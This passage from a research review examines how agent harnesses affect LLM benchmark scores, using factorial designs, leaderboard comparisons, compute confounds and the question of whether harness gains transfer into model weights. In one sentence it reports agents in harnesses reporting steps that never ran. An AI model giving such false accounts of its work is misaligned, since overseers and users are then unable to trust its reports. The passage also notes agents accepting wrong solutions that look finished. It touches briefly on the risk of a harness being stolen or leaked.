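Errors also pass from one worker to the next, and the short replies that keep contexts small make them harder to catch. If a sub-call misreads two e-mails and returns only "7", the main call cannot detect the mistake. Small error rates also compound, as in the 20-step answers. At 98% accuracy per record, all the judgments in a 62-record task are right only 29% of the time. Hurley's first version of the test had up to 62 records per task, and a separate model judged single records correctly less than half the time. The trained version got none of its 16 exact counts right. In a pipeline, errors pass from one stage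 to the next, as when a solver receives a wrong plan or draft-verify uses a wrong draft to choose which cases to retrieve.

A bug in a coded rule causes the same mistake on every question the rule applies to, and Qian and colleagues found that one faulty rule could shift a benchmark score by tens of points. Three attempts by the same builder in the same setup differed by as much as 0.20. Harnesses that used only prompts varied less but also gained less.

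A harness that overrides the model can do more harm when the model is strong. With Gemini 3.5 Flash in place of GPT-5.4-mini, the average gain from five builders fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and nearly all of the remaining gain came from BigToM. The harness made Gemini worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* reports a similar pattern for agents, with failures from dividing a task too finely, discarding useful options, and reporting steps that never ran. Harnesses that prescribed only the opening steps and left the rest to the model could solve more tasks than those that prescribed the whole procedure.

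## How much of a score comes from the harness

The harnesses that greatly raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores helped Gemini 3.5 Flash much less and lowered some of its scores. Testing only one model can't reveal this difference, so researchers run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks (a *factorial design*) and calculate how much the scores vary with the model and how much with the harness.

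### Model effect, harness effect and interaction

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $r$ into these parts:

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average over all harnesses minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the harness's average over all models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the average for that pair of model and harness minus $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$, so it is positive when a harness suits a model unusually well. $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is chance variation between runs of the same pair. With only one run per pair, nobody can separate the interaction from chance.

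In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination of model and harness twice. Their minimal harness neither compressed the history nor retried failed commands. Their full harness did both, checked each step, and could return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal harness | Full harness | Average |
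|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 59.25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 59.0% |
| Average | 53.75% | 64.5% | 59.125% |

GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal harness and trails it by 2 points in the full one. The model effects are +0.125 for GPT-5.4 and −0.125 for GLM-5.1, while the harness effects are −5.375 for the minimal harness and +5.375 for the full one. Adding the effects for GPT-5.4 in the full harness to the overall mean gives 59.125 + 0.125 + 5.375 = 64.625. The actual score is 63.5, so the interaction is −1.125. In a two-by-two grid, all four interactions have the same absolute size.

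We square these effects to compare their shares of the variation. The squares are 0.016 for the model, 28.9 for the harness and 1.27 for the interaction, so the harness accounts for 96% of the variation, the interaction for 4%, and the model for less than 0.1%.

The ranking of the models in such a grid reverses whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect. Here a small interaction was enough to reverse the ranking because the two models had almost the same average. A lead of two tasks in a hundred, even averaged over two runs, may also be due to chance.

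### Why the share differs between studies

The full experiment also included Kimi K2.6 and an intermediate harness. The same calculation for all nine model-harness pairs gives 88% for the harness, 9% for the interaction and 3% for the model. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within a harness.

However, Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close on a coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to differ widely. Adding a much weaker fourth model would have raised the model's share, even with the same harnesses. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and do not expect the same ratio elsewhere. They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs.

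Wang, Zhao and Ding tested a more varied set of models and found that the harness explained a smaller share of the variation. They ran five open-weight models in five released harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The harness and the interaction together explained about a quarter of the variation. The effect could still be large for one model and one kind of task. On questions about long patient histories, Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 49% in the ZeroClaw harness and 77% in Codex. Harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on questions they all answered.

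Other comparisons put the effects of harness and model closer together. *Claw-SWE-Bench*, as cited in *Doc2Harness* (2026), found that scores shifted by 27.4 points with the choice of harness and 29.4 with the choice of model. *How good is your harness?* (2026) estimates that choosing the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gained about as much as choosing the best model. It also found that some harnesses worked better with some models than with others. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) warns against explaining Terminal-Bench results by the harness alone, since the model still has to plan, write code and find errors.

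There is therefore no fixed percentage of a score that comes from the harness. Each share describes one set of models, harnesses and tasks.

### Large differences on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards show even larger gaps, though other differences between the runs are less well controlled. Zhang and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard harness. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness. Zhang and colleagues also cite GPT-5.4, whose score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% after an automatic search called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) rewrote its harness.

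Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models in various harnesses. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the strongest cases, a different harness reached the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance normally falls tenfold per year, so such a switch is equivalent to about two years of progress.

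These results depend heavily on the baseline. Most of the comparisons are between a harness made for one benchmark and the leaderboard's general-purpose harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues note that the specialized harnesses would have looked even better against a weaker baseline, and that they may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The regression probably also favours the harnesses, because most of them appear on only one benchmark and their effects can be fitted to it, whereas each model gets a single effect for all benchmarks. A single effect doesn't describe a model well if the model is good at coding but bad at browsing.

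### Similar scores at very different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in accuracy. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source coding agents on 50 terminal tasks:

| Harness | Qwen score | MiniMax score | Qwen tokens per solved task | MiniMax tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
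| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The scores differ by at most 8 points within a model, while the token counts differ about 40-fold. With one run on each of 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap extends from 0 to 18 points. The experiment did not detect a large effect, but it was too small to rule one out.

The 40-fold figure also needs caution because Goose reports its tokens differently from the other two. Its total for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. That is low for a loop that sends the instructions and the growing history to the model at every call, so Goose's counter may leave out much of the input. OpenHands and OpenCode count tokens the same way and differ by less than a factor of two. Vats and Golev consider the 40-fold ratio robust because it uses totals, although they list differences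 in token accounting among its possible causes.

The harness also affected how the systems failed. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands sometimes accepted a wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These differences matter to users even when the scores are equal, because a wrong solution that looks finished takes more checking than an admitted failure.

Some of the disagreement between Vats and Golev and the leaderboard studies comes from the harnesses they compared. Vats and Golev tested three coding agents that all had a command line, a loop and nearly the same system prompt, so the harnesses had fewer differences that could affect the score. Zhang and colleagues instead compared a deliberately bare harness with one that had several added controls. The studies also used different tasks, and a more elaborate harness adds little if a command line is enough to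 solve most of them.

### Better design or more computation?

Some of a harness's gain may come from the extra computation it uses, as with plan-solve and the olympiad loop. Anyone who compares harnesses without accounting for this will credit the design with gains that any use of the extra computation might have produced.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that switching the same OpenAI model from Codex to the Terminus-2 harness lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. Raising the time limit for each task closed the gap. The model could solve the tasks with Terminus-2, but the harness was too slow for the original limit.

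Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested automatic harness search against simpler ways to use the same budget. Every method had five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, starting from a harness with only a command line:

- Parallel sampling made five independent attempts in the starting harness.
- Sequential refinement gave each new attempt a summary of the last one.
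- Harness evolution used AHE to rewrite one shared harness after each round of attempts at all the tasks.
- Harness scaling rewrote the harness separately for each task.

In one condition, the model had to judge its own work. In the other, it could use the benchmark's tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. These are the averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

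| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt without tests, and with tests it beat a single attempt but not either simple method. Much of its apparent gain came from having five chances. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also report a wider lead for parallel sampling over harness evolution, 82.0% against 69.7%. But for those figures they used the tests to select the best of five parallel attempts and scored harness evolution on its average attempt, so the table gives a fairer comparison.

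A better harness is meant to help with later tasks, where no tests may be available. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore searched for a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. It averaged 63.2%, the same as the starting harness. GPT-5.4, which had gained 7.3 points in the original AHE result, gained nothing. The original search used the same benchmark for both the search and the final score. It could also retrieve harnesses that other people had tuned for that benchmark, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues switched off this retrieval in their search.

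This is good evidence against treating the 77.0% as a gain that would carry over to new tasks, but weaker evidence against harness search in general. A test set of 34 tasks could miss an improvement of a few points, ten tasks are few for choosing between harnesses, and five rounds are a short search compared with the 20 that Meta-Harness typically runs. Developers still have a practical reason to search and test on the same tasks, which is that splitting a small benchmark can leave too few for the search. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), published a month later, used all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for both for this reason, which leaves open whether its gain would carry over to new tasks.

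Wang, Zhu and colleagues did find a benefit in long games, where the starting harness left more to improve. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, they compared sequential refinement with a method that also let the model rewrite its memory, tools and instructions while it played. Rewriting all three raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3% to 77.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1% to 38.2%. Letting the models change only their memory produced smaller gains, to 59.3% and 25.9%. Some of the most useful additions were tools the models wrote themselves, such as one that showed the differences between two screens. In five other games the improvement was smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

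Both methods had the same limit of 2,000 actions in each ARC-AGI-3 game, but they may have used different numbers of tokens. The model adapted the harness to each game separately, so the experiment doesn't show that a harness adapted to one game would help in another.

Extra computation cannot explain every gain, because a better harness sometimes uses less of it. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find 15 memos that contradicted the rest of a collection of 700. Given the whole collection in a single call, the model succeeded 44% of the time, at $1.17 per problem. In mini-swe-agent, a small harness with a command line, it collected the facts in a table, wrote a program to check them, and succeeded every time, for $0.58. OpenCode, another harness, often made the model reread the memos, which raised the cost to $3.11 and lowered the success rate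 to 10%.

Sometimes a harness helps by making the model use a budget it already has. When Wang and Huang tested Mingbird, the harness for small models, they ran a model of about 2 billion parameters in three rival harnesses. Of those 54 runs, 53 stopped within two minutes, although the limit was at least ninety minutes. In such a case, subtracting the effect of computation would also remove much of the harness's contribution. An equal budget is still the right basis for comparing two ways of using it, but the harness should get credit for preventing the model from stopping early.

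### Which models gain most

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, weaker models should gain more. Pham and colleagues tested this with five models and four kinds of long-text problem, such as finding the people in a set of documents who meet several conditions. Their baseline was a single model call that included all the text, so this experiment measures a harness gain in the strict sense. The scores are averages over the four kinds of problem.

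| Model | Single call | Best harness | Worst harness | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 68.0% | 40.5% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% | 25.0% | 10.5% | 15 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 13.0% | 33 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 38.5 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |

The first four models fit the expectation, but Kimi-K2.6 started at the same score as Qwen and gained almost nothing. Picking the best of four harnesses after seeing the results makes every gain look a little larger than a user could expect from a harness chosen in advance.

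A harness can produce a large gain and still be poor value for money. Qwen scored 38.5% with OpenCode at a cost of $7.06 per problem, compared with $0.34 for a single call. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% in a single call for $0.82.

Three of the four harnesses lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average score. On a task that required matching programs with the same behaviour, it fell from 44% in a single call to 0% in OpenCode, at seven times the cost. Harnesses could also change rankings much more than in the earlier two-by-two example. On a task that required finding people who met all the conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol led GLM-5.3 by 58% to 0% in single calls but trailed it by 42% to 66% in mini-swe-agent.

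Kimi's result suggests that a model needs some ability to use a harness before it can benefit from one. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, using harnesses that collected written procedures, called skills, over a series of tasks. The next table gives their results on SWE-bench Verified. They measured each gain against a starting harness rather than a single call, and took the best result across three models that wrote the updates. The last column divides the gain by the percentage of tasks the model had failed.

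| Model | Starting score | Gain | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 points | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 points | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 points | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 points | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 points | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 points | 10% |

Mid-strength models gained the most. Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to their high starting scores. That can't be the whole explanation, since Opus started out failing about a quarter of the tasks and the new harness recovered only a tenth of those. Written procedures may not have been able to fix the remaining failures. The pattern was less regular on the other two benchmarks. On SkillsBench, Haiku gained 15.1 points, while Opus and Qwen3-32B each gained 5.8.

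The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, often failed to use what the harness offered. It loaded a skill in only 25% of its SkillsBench runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When it did load one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, as judged by another model, compared with 76% for Opus. It also followed them less closely as a run went on. Writing the skills was apparently easier than using them, since a model with 9 billion parameters produced updates that helped other models about as much as Opus's did.

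Yet very weak models can gain a lot from a harness that doesn't depend on their cooperation. In Mingbird, Wang and Huang measured a score of 0.821 for the small model gemma4:e2b, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.271 in the best of the rival harnesses. Its file checks run whether or not the model asks for them, whereas a skill has no effect until the model opens it. (Wang and Huang built the winning harness themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.)

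The assumption that strong models need less help failed in another experiment. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the prediction before collecting data, which rules out choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. The experiment tested five models with three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. The first harness was a ReAct loop, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made a plan before carrying it out.

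On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, as predicted. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. Opus scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

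An error in Anthropic's interface interrupted many of the Claude runs. These figures exclude those runs, which assumes that they would have gone as well as the others. Counting them as wrong halves the gap for Opus, to 14 points.

The ReAct loop also had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools. The two harnesses with identical tools raised Opus's odds of a correct answer by similar factors, 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools could account for much of the difference. Extra calls probably don't explain it, since the ReAct loop averaged 22 actions per hard question across the models, compared with 9 and 6 in the others.

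These experiments make it unlikely that the gain from a harness simply rises or falls with model strength. A harness helps only if the model fails in a way the harness can fix and is able to use the harness. Depending on the task, a weak model may be unable to use it, and a strong model may no longer fail in that way.

### When parts of a harness become unnecessary

A programmer usually adds a part to a harness because some model needed it. A later model may do the same work without help, and the old part then wastes tokens or hinders the model. For example, Claude Opus 5 solved the 2026 olympiad problems without the olympiad loop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect something similar on Terminal-Bench, where a command line and a basic prompt are now enough for most of the tasks a model can solve at all.

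Developers have had the same experience with working products. Zhang and colleagues cite a post by the web company Vercel about an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2. They also cite two Anthropic posts from April 2026. In their account, *Scaling Managed Agents* explains a design that keeps the harness separate from the model, because the assumptions built into a harness soon go out of date, and *Seeing like an agent* describes how Claude Code's developers changed its tools as the models improved.

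Zhang and colleagues argue that a model still depends on outside software to return errors and preserve information between calls, and they do not conclude that harnesses will disappear. They emphasize that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them. Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to remain important or become more so, though they mention that future models might write whatever tools they need. The models that wrote their own tools for ARC-AGI-3 already did some of this, but inside a harness that stored and ran the tools.

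The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that particular parts become unnecessary for particular models. The product cases have no control group, and a company can change the model, prompt and tools at the same time. Removing one part while keeping the new model fixed would give a cleaner answer. Wang, Zhao and Ding built a small harness for such tests that lets them switch off summaries, planning or direct access to tools. Hiding tools behind a search function sometimes used more tokens or lowered accuracy, although it was meant to save context.

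### What a score report should include

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a *harness card*. It would describe the computing environment and its limits, the tools, the handling of context, the rules for retrying and stopping, the logs, the checks, and the permissions. Readers could then see whether two scores come from comparable systems. But they could not learn from the card how much a difference in retry rules affects a score, and a company may not want to publish the details of its harness.

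They recommend one of two designs for comparing models. The first uses the same harness for every model. This is relatively cheap and makes the scores comparable, but the ranking holds only for that harness. In the two-by-two example, GPT-5.4 ranks first with the minimal harness and GLM-5.1 ranks first with the full one. A fixed harness can also handicap a model trained to work in a different one, which is why ARC Prize now reports two conditions.

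The second design runs every model in every harness. It needs at least two models and two harnesses, with repeated runs to distinguish an interaction between model and harness from chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest reporting how much the scores vary with each factor and how often the ranking reverses. A full grid can quickly grow to thousands of runs, such as the 8,025 on medical tasks. Starace suggests a smaller check that repeats a benchmark in just one other harness to see whether the result changes much.

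The right harness for a test depends on what the score is for. Gundlach and colleagues advise testing a model in the harness its users will have if the aim is to predict everyday performance, and taking the best result from several harnesses if the aim is to find the most a system can do. Vats and Golev would also report the number of tokens, the waiting time and the types of failure, because two systems with the same score can differ greatly in all three.

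## Why a harness gain does not enter the model

However large the harness's share of a score is, the model loses all of it on leaving the harness. This follows from how a call works:

1. The model's reply to a context $c$ is a random draw from the distribution $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$. With fixed sampling settings, this distribution depends only on the weights $\theta$ and the context.
2. During a run, the harness chooses contexts, stores replies and executes code. None of these operations changes $\theta$.
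3. The weights after the run are therefore the same as before it.
4. A standalone test gives the model a context $c_0(x)$ for each task $x$. This context holds the task and a fixed prompt, and nothing from any harness run.
5. The same weights and the same context give the same distribution over answers, so the expected standalone score cannot move.

If $g(x, y)$ is the grade for answer $y$ to task $x$, and the test has $N$ tasks, the expected score is

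$$S(M, \text{none}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid c_0(x)) \, g(x, y).$$

The harness $H$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A model can go through a million cases in a harness and be no better at the next one without the harness, whereas a person who works through a thousand cases with a checklist usually gets better at them, because the brain changes as it works. As Zhao and colleagues put it, the overall system can improve while the model itself remains brittle.

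Some products break one of the steps. If a company trains its model every night on the day's traces, step 2 fails. If a chatbot's memory feature inserts notes from earlier sessions, step 4 fails because the notes change the context of the standalone test. Reusing cached computations for text the model has already read doesn't break any step, since it saves time without changing the weights or the context.

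### Unchanged weights, transfer and capacity

"The gain does not enter the model" can mean three things, which need very different evidence.

The *unchanged-weights claim*, just proved, is that running a harness does not change the model's standalone score. A tester can check it without a benchmark by confirming that the weights have not changed, for example by comparing the files. The claim is rather uninformative, because it holds however well or badly the harness works.

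The *transfer claim* is that training a model on harness runs does not automatically give it the skill the harness provided. This training changes the weights, so the argument above no longer applies and only experiments can test the claim. A good experiment trains a model on the runs, removes the harness, and measures how much of the gain remains on new problems. It also needs a comparison model that gets the same amount of training on the same problems with ordinary correct answers, since practice alone could raise the score. One clear failure is enough to show that transfer isn't automatic, but not that it is impossible, because a different training method might have worked.

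The *capacity claim* is that some harness computations are beyond any model of a given size, whatever its weights. Establishing this takes a proof that covers every possible setting of the weights, because any number of failed training runs could have missed weights that would work. Gai and colleagues give such a proof for a particular class of networks and a particular search problem, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Experiments can make the claim more or less plausible for real models. For instance, if larger students learn from traces that smaller ones can't learn from, the smaller students' failure is probably not due to the traces.

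A harness certainly leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is less certain whether training can transfer the harness's gains to a student model, or whether the student has the capacity to learn them. Both could depend on the harness, the training method and the student's size.

### Where the gain is instead

If the gain isn't in the weights, it must come from elsewhere in the system. There are five main sources, and most harnesses use several. Removing a part shows whether the gain depended on it, but finding out why often takes a second test.

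| Source of the gain | Effect of removing it | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information, such as the labelled reactions in draft-verify | The model falls back on what it learned in training, which may be nothing if the documents are private | Fill the store with unrelated documents and keep the number of calls and tokens the same |
| Stored state, such as the log in PRO-LONG | Scores fall on tasks too long for one context and barely change on short ones | Compare short and long versions of the same task |
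| Extra computation, such as voting or a separate planning call | Scores fall, especially where one call runs out of tokens | Give the model alone the same total number of tokens |
| Outside checks, such as a test suite or Lean | The model still produces right answers, but the user can't tell which they are | Compare pass@k with the accuracy of the answers the system selects |
| The builder's knowledge of the task, such as coded rules for theory-of-mind questions | Scores fall even if the model keeps its documents and token budget | Move the harness to an unfamiliar task, or put the same knowledge into a single prompt |

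The contributions of a harness's parts need not add up to their combined gain. Suppose a system scores 60 with two checks that catch the same mistakes, 60 with either check alone, and 50 with neither. Removing one check at a time would suggest that both are useless, although together they add 10 points. The opposite can happen when two parts work only in combination, such as a log and the tool that searches it. Removing either one then eliminates the whole gain from the pair, so adding the two losses would count it twice.

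Zhao and colleagues use a related classification to predict which gains training can move into a model. They expect procedures such as planning and self-checking to transfer fully, because the model could in principle carry them out using only the task and its own knowledge. They expect draft-verify to transfer only in part, because its memory bank stays outside the model. Live search results and program output cannot transfer at all, though a model might learn when to run a search or a program.

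One suggested check is to run the harness without its privileged information, which is material the model won't have later, such as a reference solution or a bank of labelled cases. If most of the gain remains, it came from the procedure. Plan-solve passes this check because its whole gain came from runs without a reference solution.

This classification is based on whether the model has the necessary information, not on how much computation it takes to use it. All the information needed to factor a 300-digit number is in the number itself, but that doesn't mean a model could learn to state the factors in one reply. A procedure that adds no information may still need more computation than a single call allows, so the capacity claim needs its own evidence.

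### Was the ability there all along?

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the harness only reveals what the model could already do. In plan-solve, the same network, $p_\theta$, generates every token of both the plan and the solution, without tools or outside documents. On this view, the low standalone score was a poor measurement of the model's ability, and the harness corrected it.

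Zhang and colleagues defend an ambitious version of this idea in *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, which they summarize as "AI models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities." They argue that people could get much of that leap by managing existing models better, though they acknowledge that it is natural to expect it to come from scaling up a single network, as earlier leaps did.

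Two of them worked through an example. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, used LongCoT-mini, a set of 500 problems made of connected sub-problems. The benchmark's creators argue that models fail at such problems even though they can solve the sub-problems separately. Zhang and Khattab put GPT-5.2 into a recursive harness, where it could write code and send parts of a problem to further calls:

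| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 in the recursive harness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| Total | 38.7% | 50.6% |

The traces showed that the losses occurred because, in mathematics and computer science, the model often tried to solve a sub-problem by brute force until the Python session crashed, and because it rarely checked the answers its sub-calls returned. Zhang and Khattab had Claude Code read the traces overnight and write a page of tips, including a worked example with an invented problem and advice against brute force. With the tips, the total rose to 65.6%.

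So 38.7% and 50.6% were both poor estimates of what people could achieve with GPT-5.2. It is harder to say whether the ability was already in the model. LongCoT points out that a coding environment inflates the chess and logic scores, because the model can write a solver and let Python do the search. Writing the solver counts as the model's ability, but the search takes place outside the network. The tips also came from traces of the same 500 problems that produced the final score, so some of the last 15 points may not carry over to new problems.

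Zhang and Khattab only briefly describe the most useful test, in which they gave GPT-5.2 a similar set of tips without the harness. They revised these tips more than the ones for the harness, but the results were generally worse than with the original prompt. They think the tips gave the model the right way to divide the problem, but it had difficulty keeping track of the parts in its own reasoning. They give no figures, and someone else might find a better prompt.

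People use "the model can do it" to mean three different things, and the objection is persuasive largely because it switches between them. A model may be able to do each step when given that step, do the whole task in a single call with a good enough prompt, or do the whole task unaided from an ordinary request. GPT-5.2 could apparently do the individual steps of many LongCoT problems that it failed to solve in full. In this trial, better prompting did not close the gap, but a program that stored intermediate results and ran code closed a good part of it.

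A model can be far better at the single steps of a task than at the whole task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, it takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually managed five or six disks in a single call, and their success rate dropped to zero beyond that. Meyerson and colleagues solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

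Their harness gives each call a single move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The harness discards any reply that is too long or badly formatted, as a sign that the model was confused. It keeps sampling until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call. If each vote is right with probability $p$, errors are independent and there is only one rival answer, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is

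$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

Suppose the model makes one mistake per thousand moves, which is roughly the error rate Meyerson and colleagues found for replies of normal length. The chance of a perfect run is practically zero with $k = 1$, where the first answer wins, about 35% with $k = 2$, and 99.9% with $k = 3$, the value they used. Real errors weren't quite independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting, but the finished run contained no mistakes.

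Voting is probably not the whole explanation. At one error per thousand moves, a model should complete the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle about a third of the time without voting. The earlier single-call tests failed well before that. They used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a short, clean context for each move also helped.

Could GPT-4.1 mini solve the 20-disk puzzle all along? It could certainly make each move. But the strategy was in the prompt, the harness carried the position from one call to the next, and the votes removed the errors. Meyerson and colleagues chose this setup deliberately, to test whether a model can execute a plan rather than whether it can think of one. (Models often suggest the same strategy when asked for one, so supplying it was less of a gift than it may seem.)

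If doing each step were enough, the objection would imply that models have abilities they clearly lack. Every computation in an ordinary computer breaks down into simple logical operations, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. A model that can reliably evaluate a NAND gate could therefore run a chess engine or a weather forecast, given a harness that called it enough times and passed the outputs to the right gates. Nobody would say that the model had a latent ability to forecast the weather, because the harness determines how the gates combine to produce the forecast. Similarly, in the proof by Gai and colleagues, the model only looks up whether two points in a graph are connected, and the harness finds the path.

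A harness gain can nevertheless contain some latent ability, and in principle one can measure how much. Let $P^*$ be the best possible prompt for a single call. Then

$$S(M,H) - S(M,\text{none}) = \big[S(M,P^*) - S(M,\text{none})\big] + \big[S(M,H) - S(M,P^*)\big].$$

The part in the first brackets is ability that a good prompt would have revealed, and the rest needs the harness. Since nobody can try every prompt, the best one found so far gives a lower limit for the revealed part and an upper limit for the rest. For LongCoT-mini, the revealed part looks close to zero, which leaves up to 27 points for the harness. In the constrained writing task from the early self-correction experiments, by contrast, a better first prompt helped far more than self-correction did. For plan-solve, the split is unknown because Zhao and colleagues report no comparable single call.

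The objection is strongest when a model writes its own harness. GPT-5.4-mini did this for the theory-of-mind questions, so at least some of the management skill was also in its weights. In that case, "latent" means that the model can build the help it needs when given the opportunity. This ability helps predict what people will be able to do with the model, but it isn't the same as answering correctly when asked.

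### The whole system as the unit

One objection to the standalone score is that it measures something no one uses, since every chatbot and coding assistant comes with a harness. Vats and Golev argue that comparing models by name alone is incomplete, because the cost, the waiting time and the amount of supervision all depend on the combination of model and harness.

Zhou and colleagues trace this view to earlier work, including that of the psychologist Donald Norman, who argued that a tool for thinking often changes the task instead of strengthening the mind. A map, for example, lets a traveller see spatial relations that would otherwise be hidden. They also cite the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed that notebooks and similar aids can be part of a person's thinking. Zhou and colleagues don't commit to that stronger thesis, but they take from it the practical lesson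 that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice, and that performance depends on where the designer draws it.

If the boundary between model and harness is a choice, testing the model alone is no more correct than testing the two together. We judge surveyors by the work they do with their instruments, for example. The choice of a minimal setup is also arbitrary, as the three baselines for SWE-agent showed. For someone deciding which product to buy, the whole system is clearly the right thing to evaluate.

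It is worth looking at the model separately because the parts of a system don't always stay together. Companies put new models into old harnesses, and outsiders may obtain one part without the other. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the consequences of a theft depend on how closely the model and harness are matched. A thief needs both if they work well only as a pair, but if the harness improves almost any model, a leak of the harness alone could make many models more capable. They note that Claude Code's code leaked by accident in March 2026, and that companies discuss harness security much less than weight security.

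A thief would put stolen weights into some other harness, so the model's standalone score doesn't show what the thief could do with them. The score is useful for checking whether training has changed the model, and what the model can still do when part of the harness fails or a developer removes it.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

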